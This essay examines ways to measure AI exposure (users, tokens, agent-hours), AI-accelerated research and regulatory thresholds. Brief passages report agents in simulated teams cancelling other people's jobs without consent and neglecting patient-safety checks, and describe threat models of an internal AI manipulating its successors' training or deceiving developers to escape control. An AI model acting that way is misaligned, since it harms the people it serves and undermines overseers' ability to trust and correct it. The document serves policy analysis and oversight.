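Deployment volume, the amount people use a model in a given period, sets the exposure in the risk formula. Analysts can count it in users, tokens or agent-hours, and one count can fall while the others rise. Suppose 100 lawyers at a firm each exchange 20,000 tokens a day with a chatbot. The firm then cancels their accounts and uses a single account to run 50 agents around the clock, with each agent writing 35 tokens a second. The firm's users fall from 100 to one, while its tokens rise from 2 million a day to about 150 million and its agent-hours from zero to 1,200 a day. The model can now mislead fewer lawyers directly, but it has far more chances to delete a file or miss a court deadline.

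### Counting users

The most detailed proposal for counting users comes from *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It defines a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly, and proposes measuring this as the number of registered users who send the model more than N requests within a time T. The study suggests a month for T, and an N high enough to exclude people who try the model once but low enough to include casual users. If a website doesn't require registration, its operator would count IP addresses instead, which is less accurate because one person can use several.

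This measure is a flow, unlike the count of registered accounts in Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act.

Only the companies that offer a model know how many people use it. Röttger and colleagues reject public substitutes such as download counts and surveys, because downloads don't measure use and few people know which version of a model they are using. They propose that every company with more than a certain number of users, including companies that host other developers' models, report its user count for each model every month. The regulator would add up each model's users across companies. They expect the reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies, and suggest that reach might become relevant to systemic risk at millions of users. They would start the reporting several months before fixing either threshold, because nobody outside the companies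 has the data needed to set them.

Röttger and colleagues are concerned about bias. A chatbot that favours one side of a political question, or repeats gender stereotypes in the stories it writes, has a small effect on each user, but the effects add up if millions of people use it. A model doesn't have to be advanced to do this. They think such risks are probably less severe than those from frontier capabilities, but are almost certainly occurring already because so many people use these models.

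The second claim is plausible, but it is based on reasoning rather than measurement. Röttger and colleagues don't estimate how far any chatbot has moved public opinion. A monthly user count can't provide that estimate because it measures only how many people a model could influence. They write that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes". Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating disruptions may be an exception, but it involves many AI systems, whereas the JRC study considers one model at a time.

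### People whom a user count leaves out

Röttger and colleagues exclude indirect exposure, such as reading an article an AI wrote or seeing posts it selected. They argue that including it would put every internet user within reach of the major models and make the measure useless. But without it, the figure can be badly misleading for the harm they are concerned about. If 20 journalists use a biased model to write articles for 5 million readers, the model's measured reach is only 20 people.

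They also leave out critical settings such as hospitals, banks and power grids, where what the model controls matters most. An engineer who lets a model adjust a regional power grid counts as one user, the same as a student who asks it for help with an essay. The study also excludes job losses, because they result from AI use in general and the Act regulates individual models.

Counting each model's users separately creates another gap. Suppose a developer has 12 million users spread evenly over four versions of its chatbot, and the threshold is 5 million users. Each version has only 3 million, so none reaches the threshold, even if all four learned the same bias from the same training data.

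Many people use a model through another company's app, which sends their requests to the model through an API. The model's developer may see one customer when the app has a million users. The JRC proposal addresses this by requiring the app's operator to report as well, but it has no similar remedy for agents. Cedar, the invented developer that runs 100,000 agents on its own research, might report a few hundred employees as users, or a single account.

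### From a percentage of users to a number of people

User counts are most informative when we also know how often a problem occurs per user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives such rates for three kinds of distress. Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis* reports that OpenAI's chief executive then put the number of weekly users at 800 million. The news report *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two rates into numbers of people, and the third can be converted the same way.

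| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

These groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. As with monthly user counts, adding up the weekly figures would not give a yearly total.

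The table's figures measure only exposure, meaning how many people a bad reply could hurt in a given week. They don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of the people counted would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have got useful help from it.

OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide and by about 80% in those about emotional attachment. It did not publish the rate itself for ordinary use. Its published test scores, between 91% and 97%, come from deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns that the errors in them don't represent average use. Even without the rate for ordinary use, the reductions show how growth can offset a safer model. The number of bad replies returns to its old level once there are 2.9 times as many conversations of that kind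 after a 65% reduction, or five times as many after an 80% reduction.

The choice of unit affects how common a problem appears. Signs of psychosis or mania are seven times as frequent per user as per message, because even someone in a crisis sends many ordinary messages. If heavy users sent twice as many messages about cooking, the rate per message would fall even though no one's mental health had improved.

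### Counting tokens

Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, so they count tokens precisely. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products in May 2026. The research firm Exponential View put the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Both figures had been growing roughly tenfold a year.

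A token total depends on whether it includes the text that models read as well as the text they write. Google's figure very likely includes both. If its models read eight tokens for every one they write, as Epoch AI assumes, they write only about 130 million tokens a second. A legal threshold of 500 million tokens a second would cover Google if it counted both, but not if it counted only the text that models write.

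Meta's employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, about 700 million per employee. Google processes that many in 14 hours, and Epoch AI thinks many of those come from short summaries of search results. A wrong summary can mislead someone, while an agent with access to a company's software can break that software. If much of Meta's total came from coding agents, the same number of tokens carried quite different risks at the two companies, and a regulator couldn't see that difference from the totals alone.

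A token count can also rise sharply without an increase in the number of tasks. NVIDIA, which sells the chips and has an interest in high demand, cites data from the model marketplace OpenRouter showing that a single agent request uses 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat request. If the number of requests stayed the same but a tenth of them switched from chat to agents, total tokens would rise to 2.4 times their previous level. That increase would point to a change in risk, because agents can act, but people pasting longer documents into their chats could raise the count just as much.

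Tokens from a strong model and a weak one also count equally. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, a cheaper open-weight model. A company that switched from Opus to Kimi and kept its budget would use five times as many tokens, perhaps to do the same work. Over time, token counts also understate growth in capability, because small models improve and the same number of tokens comes from more capable systems each year.

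### Deriving agent-hours from compute

For the errors agents make, the natural unit of exposure is the agent-hour. Developers and their customers can record agent-hours directly from the logs of agent sessions. An outsider who knows only the compute has to estimate:

agent-hours per month = FLOP used to run agents per month ÷ FLOP per agent-hour

The post *Counting AGIs* uses the same division to estimate how many future AI systems capable of doing people's work could run at once.

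The earlier data center has 10,000 chips and a peak speed of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If it runs only agents, at 20% of that speed, it performs 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s × 2.59 × 10⁶ seconds, or 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in a 30-day month. The agents use the example model with 100 billion active parameters, which takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Each agent writes 35 tokens a second, the lowest speed that Epoch AI assumes users will accept, so it writes 126,000 tokens an hour.

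Agents also read instructions, files and the results of their own actions. In one of Epoch AI's two agent settings, a model reads 25 tokens for every token it writes, which brings the total to 3.3 million tokens an hour, or 6.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. But an agent often rereads the same text at each step, and the system can avoid repeating earlier calculations by storing them. The table shows how much this storage matters. The last column uses the earlier illustrative rate of one serious error per million agent-hours.

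| Text that the model processes | FLOP per agent-hour | Agents at once | Agent-hours per month | Expected serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ | 286,000 | 206 million | 206 |
| Output and a tenth of the input, the rest stored | 8.8 × 10¹⁶ | 82,000 | 59 million | 59 |
| Output and all the input | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 11,000 | 7.9 million | 8 |

The same operations could therefore support anywhere from 8 million to 206 million agent-hours. Even with the exact number of chips and their utilization, an inspector could not estimate agent-hours precisely without knowing what the agents were reading.

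Memory speed also limits how many agents a chip can run. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives Nvidia's results for one large model, which show that a GB300 chip can run 57.5 agents at once and an older H200 can run 1.4. The GB300 runs about 41 times as many agents, although it is only about 2.5 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. Estimates of agent-hours from compute should therefore use measured performance for the particular chip and model where possible, and treat the division above as a rough check.

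An accurate total of agent-hours would still treat all hours as equal. An hour counts the same whether an agent can only read a company's files or can delete them. The total also doesn't account for speed, although a faster agent can take more actions in an hour.

### Capacity to run agents is not use

Inference capacity caps agent-hours. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) bases its figure on chip sales and measurements of how well each type of chip runs models. Computing power grew 2.6-fold over the same year, so each unit of it could run about 1.8 times as many agents. If the error rate per agent-hour and the share of capacity in use had stayed the same, the expected number of errors would have grown 4.6-fold. A regulator who tracked only computing power would have expected errors to grow 2.6-fold.

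But the share of capacity in use can change. Chips can stand idle or train models, and the estimate doesn't count the agents that people actually ran. Growth in tokens is some evidence of growth in agent use, although the token counts include ordinary chats. If use began at a tenth of capacity and grew tenfold a year while capacity grew 4.6-fold, it would reach full capacity in about three years. Until then, exposure could grow more than twice as fast as capacity.

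Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, project capacity further ahead. They use planned memory shipments to estimate how many chips manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027, then multiply this by the number of agents per chip. If these agents ran the most capable models without a break, they could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, the equivalent of 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so the range corresponds to about 33 million to 167 million agents. With a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

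At the illustrative error rate, 33 million agents would cause about 24,000 serious errors a month. This figure assumes that every chip runs agents all the time. In a separate revenue estimate, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers. Applying that share here would reduce the figure to about 4,800. They also point out that demand may not keep up with supply. Use inside AI companies would add to the total without appearing in sales.

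### More agents do not always mean proportionally more risk

Multiplying agent-hours by an error rate assumes that an agent behaves the same way alone and in a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the same job to one agent and to a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers who all ran on the same Claude model. In one job, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

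With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, missing about 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients in the 100 test records. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but only about one with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the other four had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's capability nor how it behaved when working alone reliably predicted how a team would behave.

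Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which group members leave a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis job, but they explained the recommender results less well. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one of the eight programmers responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety document. The team still had nine agents, so the improvement would not have shown up in a count of agents.

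That experiment compared one agent with nine, so it can't show how risk changes as a team grows. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested a range of team sizes. It gave 4 to 16 researchers an agent each and made the agents share a budget that was too small for everyone's jobs. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. The number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6 with Sonnet 5 and rose only from about 3.3 to 4 with GPT-5.6-sol. Part of the change may come from differences between the scenarios for each team size.

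The main harm in that experiment was unfinished work. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other completed jobs worth 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% when one agent handled everyone's requests. GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. This kind of harm could grow faster than the number of agents. Four agents form 6 pairs and sixteen form 120, so if every pair were equally likely to clash, sixteen agents would have 20 times as many clashes as four.

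Agents can also waste resources by all making the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test in which nine jobs were waiting for two resources, one with room for six jobs and the other for two. When the agents saw the same record of an earlier success, they all chose the larger resource in each of 24 runs, so they completed six jobs per run when eight were possible. Adding agents would not have helped, because they would probably have joined the same queue.

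Instructions can matter more than the number of agents. Paliskara and colleagues also simulated a fully booked clinic where each caller's agent had to get an urgent patient an appointment and rebook whoever lost theirs. Teams of Opus 5 agents failed in 29.5% of cases. With clearer booking instructions, such teams failed in 4.7%. A single agent that handled every caller without those instructions failed in 15.7%.

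Agent-hours are therefore a reasonable measure of exposure when agents work on separate jobs for separate customers. When agents share a database, a budget or a calendar, assessors also need to know how many agents share it and which of them is responsible for the result. All these experiments were simulations, and *Aligning AI Teams* tested only Claude models. They are therefore better evidence that harm can be out of proportion to agent-hours than of how large the discrepancy is in real companies.

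### A dangerous use that barely registers

The main weakness of every volume measure is that one expert's misuse hardly changes it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks, for about $1,000 each, on six versions of Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users. The model derived the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

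An attacker who spent $1,000 at the price Epoch AI calculates for Kimi K2.6 would get about 83 million output tokens. Google's models generate that many in less than a second. A single agent writing 35 tokens a second would need about 660 hours, which is less than 0.01% of the monthly agent-hours in even the lowest row of the data center table. A count of users would include the attacker as one person. If the attacker ran the open-weight model on private hardware, none of these measures would include the attack. Röttger and colleagues leave out people who host a model only for themselves, because there are too few of them to affect a count in the millions. That is sensible for studying bias, but it excludes the people who would most want to avoid a provider's checks.

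Broad measures of harm can miss such events too. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked US adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase since the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This is useful evidence against a large rise in everyday attacks, but a poll would probably miss a break-in at one water company.

A provider can look for rare kinds of use by examining what people write, as OpenAI did for signs of distress. OpenAI notes that a detector sensitive enough to find most cases of something so rare will also flag some people wrongly. Suppose 100 of 800 million users are planning a serious attack, and a detector finds all of them but also flags one in every 10,000 other users. The provider would have to rule out about 80,000 innocent people to find the 100.

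## What happens when a developer's own AI use speeds up AI progress?

A developer uses its own models in research to write code, run experiments and produce training data, but public figures hardly cover this work. The work is a flow, measured in agent-hours per month, and it adds to two stocks: the developer's knowledge of how to train AI efficiently, and the models built with that knowledge. Better models then get more research done per hour, so the flow of research grows even if the developer buys no more chips.

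### When growth speeds up and when it fades

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how research produces new ideas. A version that includes computing power shows where the feedback can lead:

g = θ × Lᵃ × Kᵇ ÷ Aᶜ

- A is the stock of algorithmic knowledge, measured by how much capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of training compute.
- g is the growth rate of A, as a fraction per year.
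- L is the research labour that people and AI do per year.
- K is the compute used for experiments per year.
- a and b set how strongly progress responds to labour and to experiment compute.
- c sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as A grows.
- θ is a constant that depends on the units.

If a is 0.5, quadrupling labour doubles the growth rate. If c is 0.5, quadrupling A halves the growth rate unless labour or compute also grows.

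When people do the research, L grows only as fast as the developer can hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips, and algorithms twice as good let those chips do twice as much research, L grows in proportion to A. The equation then becomes g = k × Kᵇ × Aᵃ⁻ᶜ, where k is another constant. If a is greater than c, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If c is greater, ideas get harder to find faster than AI labour grows, and growth slows.

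The table assumes that experiment compute stays constant and the first doubling of A takes six months.

| a − c | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 13% shorter | 35 months |
| 0 | Same length | 60 months |
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 121 months |

In the first row, the doubling times shorten so quickly that A would become infinite after 46 months. A shortage of chips, the time a training run takes, or some other limit would have to prevent that. In the last row, growth in experiment compute could keep progress going.

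Nobody knows a and c well enough to say which row is closest to reality. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes that some economic models predict many years of progress compressed into months, but it also describes significant disagreement.

### Doubling progress takes more than doubling labour

AI progress compounds, so doubling its speed means squaring the yearly gain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, gives an example in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years' progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold that year, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress at the usual rate.

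In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) of METR estimates how much extra labour this takes. Cotra assumes that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, and that labour and experiment compute matter about equally. With a = 0.5, that requires four to nine times as much labour. After several months of faster progress, the easier ideas are gone, so Cotra puts the labour needed today at roughly ten times the old level.

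Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's estimate but only weakly supports it. METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey at Anthropic provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and because people answer such questions inaccurately.

Counts of code are also a poor measure of productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If coding took half of an engineer's time and became eight times as fast while everything else stayed the same, the engineer would get only 1.8 times as much done. Even instant coding would only double the engineer's output. Thomas Kwa points out that when other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can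 raise output only up to a fixed limit.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic answers this objection by arguing that most progress between major breakthroughs is incremental work of the kind its Claude models already do well, so gains could compound even if Claude never learns to judge which research is worth doing. But gains can keep compounding only while the share of work left to people keeps shrinking. If people still had to do 5% of the work at the old speed, the total speed-up could never exceed 20-fold.

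### Models with no outside users

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to release it. Model 2 therefore had no outside users and earned no revenue from customers, so a regulator could not have detected its use from either figure.

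Such models may become more common. In *Scoop*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. The sources describe a debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Mills also links unreleased models to the Hugging Face attack, so they have already caused harm outside the companies that built them.

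Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A pause like this limits misuse by customers because it keeps new models away from them. But it doesn't in itself reduce the hours those models spend on research, and it could increase them by freeing up chips.

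Even a count of all agent-hours, inside and outside the company, could miss the feedback, because only the hours spent on AI research count towards L. Suppose a developer's models work 100 million agent-hours a month, almost all for customers. If the developer moves 1% of those hours to its own research, the total stays the same, but the research team gains as many hours as 6,250 full-time employees work in a month.

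The earlier risk formula, which multiplies exposure by the harm per use, also fits this case badly. An hour of successful research does no harm when it happens, but it makes the next model more capable and may also pass on a fault. Anthropic recognises the second danger in its policy, noting that an AI system used extensively inside an AI company could manipulate how its successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge their safety.

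### Company thresholds on the speed of progress

Most thresholds in company frameworks concern what a model can do, but for AI research, some companies have added a threshold on how fast capabilities improve.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026 and still listed as current in December, has two alternative tests. The first is a capability level, met if models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a rate, met if "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" and automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic compares this rate with progress without significant AI help, using both the rate it would expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models. An earlier version could have been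 read as referring to researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant progress in capabilities.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level when its effect, compared with 2024, is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". It reaches the "Critical" level if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it causes a generational improvement in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and sustains that pace for several months. Only the second Critical test measures a rate of progress.

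OpenAI's threshold rate is much higher than Anthropic's. If normal progress is ninefold a year, Anthropic's doubling of speed gives 81-fold progress a year, and OpenAI's fivefold speed gives about 59,000-fold. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. For a model that reaches Anthropic's threshold, Anthropic's policy calls for stronger security and monitoring, and for outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers the model. The policy also commits Anthropic to delaying development as needed if the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

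To see how a rate threshold differs from a capability threshold, suppose two developers have models that score 160 and 150 on a capability index. The leader gains 15 points a year. The follower used to gain 15 but now gains 30. The leader would reach a capability threshold of 165 after four months, and the follower would reach it after six. If the threshold were instead double a developer's old rate of progress, the follower would already meet it, while the leader would never meet it at its current pace. After a year, the follower's models would be ahead, 180 to 175.

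The rate of progress is also a property of a company rather than of a model. The same model could double the speed of research at a company with a million chips and make little difference at one with a thousand. If a company ran short of chips, its progress could fall back below the threshold even though its models were just as capable as before.

Rates take time to measure. Three months after the follower's pace doubled, its score would be less than 4 points above the old trend, a gap that a single unusually good model could explain. Anthropic estimated in spring 2026 that progress had sped up 1.86-fold if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28-fold if it began with Opus 4.6, the next major model. OpenAI's framework calls its speed test a lagging indicator for this reason and pairs it with a test of what the model can do. Anthropic addresses the problem with the word "expect",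 which lets the company act on a forecast.

### Anthropic's threshold, met on a forecast

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Benzinga (2026), the company had lowered its confidence in this judgement because its most concrete tests were no longer capturing improvements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less confidence in a private version of the report, where its central estimate was a speed-up just below twofold and it considered a larger one, above twofold, plausible. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

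METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so a yes-or-no threshold made the August report look more reassuring than its evidence was.

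In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it announced that it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the stock market filing, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A document released a day earlier with Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that the model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole.

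Acting on a forecast gives a developer time to prepare before progress speeds up. But outsiders can't check the forecast without the developer's internal data, and another developer with the same data could decide that it expects a smaller speedup.

### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

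METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
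| Index, other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Index, all developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look steeper, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

Including recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that data from the public models alone could be explained by one jump at the first Mythos model, with progress otherwise at its old pace, but that the recent internal models rule out this explanation.

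The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the speed. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for this. Cotra writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected them, but readers cannot check much of the argument.

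Cotra reads METR's results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold on observed progress, but the 80% figure leaves room for doubt. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have run at 1.2 times the old rate. AI would then have multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2), which is less than double. Whether Anthropic crossed the threshold would therefore depend on which of the policy's two comparisons applies, the one with the old rate or the one with the rate expected without AI. METR's margins of error are wide enough that progress could be above or below double on either comparison.

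It is unclear whether the acceleration will continue. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent it, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra argues that if the gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In the equation, the gains compound only if *a* stays above *c*. One year of doubled progress can't establish this, because a one-time jump in labour would also raise growth for a while, then let it fade as ideas got harder to find.

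AI could become essential to a developer's research without making progress faster. If ideas get harder to find, the developer needs more research labour each year just to maintain the same pace, and AI could supply that labour. The developer would then stay below a threshold on the speed of progress even if AI did most of the research.

### What the law requires for internal use

California's SB 53 deals with internal use most directly. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers the risk of an internally used model getting around oversight. Developers also send the state summaries of internal-use risk, but these are exempt from the public records law, so outsiders may never see them. A developer must report a critical safety incident if an internal model deceives the developer to escape its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

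SB 53 limits catastrophic risk to single incidents in which a model helps create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Rapid progress doesn't in itself count. A developer could double its speed of progress without having to tell the state, unless its assessment linked the change to one of these dangers.

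The EU's AI Act is less clear about internal use. It imposes duties on providers that place a model on the market. Its preamble exempts internal use only if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. The exemption isn't meant to free models with systemic risk from their duties. A regulator could argue that a model that writes the code for next year's chatbot is essential to that product. The developer could reply that it has never placed the research model on any market, including Europe's.

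The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses this feedback more directly. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that can create systemic risk. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to describe to the AI Office how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the description is part of a report due before the model goes on the market, and by then the model may have spent months helping to build its successor.

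## What could supplement a training-compute threshold, and could it be checked?

A training-compute threshold does not cover small models that use a lot of inference on each task or weak models that millions of people use. It can cover a strong model that its developer uses only internally, but many duties begin only on release. Researchers have therefore proposed additional triggers based on a company's spending, a model's test results or the amount of inference.

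Three invented companies show what each proposal would cover. Birch, from the earlier comparison, has a weak chatbot with 40 million daily users. Cedar runs 100,000 agents around the clock on an unreleased model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Dogwood, a new example, spends $40 million a year on development and trained a model with 32 billion active parameters using 8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. Each month it completes 10,000 long research assignments for a few paying laboratories, using 50 million tokens on each.

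### Regulating companies by their research spending

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should target large developers instead of particular models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only research aimed at broadly capable models counts. They offer the $1 billion figure as an illustration and also consider counting only spending on compute.

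Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly argue that many dangers come from how a company operates. A foreign state could steal a badly guarded training method, or an employee could sabotage a safety system. Two models could be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. They compare AI with banking, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug that has already shipped rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does later, so product-by-product approval suits drugs better than it suits AI.

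With a spending trigger, lawmakers also avoid some awkward decisions that a training-compute threshold raises. They would otherwise have to decide whether all the compute that runs a model counts as training if the model keeps learning while customers use it. They would also have to decide whether the law covers a small model built to a more efficient design that a model above the threshold produced. Under a spending trigger, neither decision affects which companies the law covers. The law also doesn't have to define what counts as a new model, because it can require companies to report at regular intervals on everything they are training, storing or running.

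One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that attempts would be obvious. They give more weight to the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies far below the threshold. They think large developers would still need special rules in that case, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. This problem could grow as chips improve, because the same budget buys more computing each year.

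Of the three companies, only Cedar comes near the threshold. It has no revenue, so California doesn't count it as large, but a spending test can still cover it. Suppose Cedar spent $1.2 billion of its $2 billion in 2025, when it trained the model, and $400 million in each of 2024 and 2026. The sample text would cover Cedar in 2025 and 2026 but not in 2027, even if its agents were still running. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month total would avoid this sudden loss of coverage.

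### Testing capability with a stated budget

A capability test can cover a small company's model if the model is given enough inference compute during the test. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a model's score as a curve over a wide range of token budgets, and comparing models only at matched budgets. Caparelli Piochi also wants tests to take the inference budget into account. Neither work sets a legal threshold, but a rule based on them could cover any model that completes at least half of a given set of tasks with up to 50 million tokens per task. If Dogwood's model completed 20% of the tasks with 1 million tokens each and 55% with 50 million, the rule would cover it, but a test limited to 1 million tokens per task would not show that.

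The strongest argument for such a trigger is that it measures what a model can do, however the developer achieved it. The whole curve is useful because it shows what people could do with the model at different budgets, from those with little money to well-funded groups.

The rule would have to specify many test conditions besides the budget. McFadyen and colleagues gave each model five independent runs per task and allowed up to 999 submissions in each run. When a run passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced earlier steps with a summary so the model could continue. The rule would also have to specify whether the model gets feedback on its answers, since each of these choices can change the score. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Even a score that has stopped rising may reflect a time limit in the test rather than a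 limit in the model.

Testing with large token budgets need not be expensive. One of the security tests that McFadyen and colleagues used has 71 tasks. The UK AI Security Institute reported that runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each. At that rate, running every task five times would cost about $3,600.

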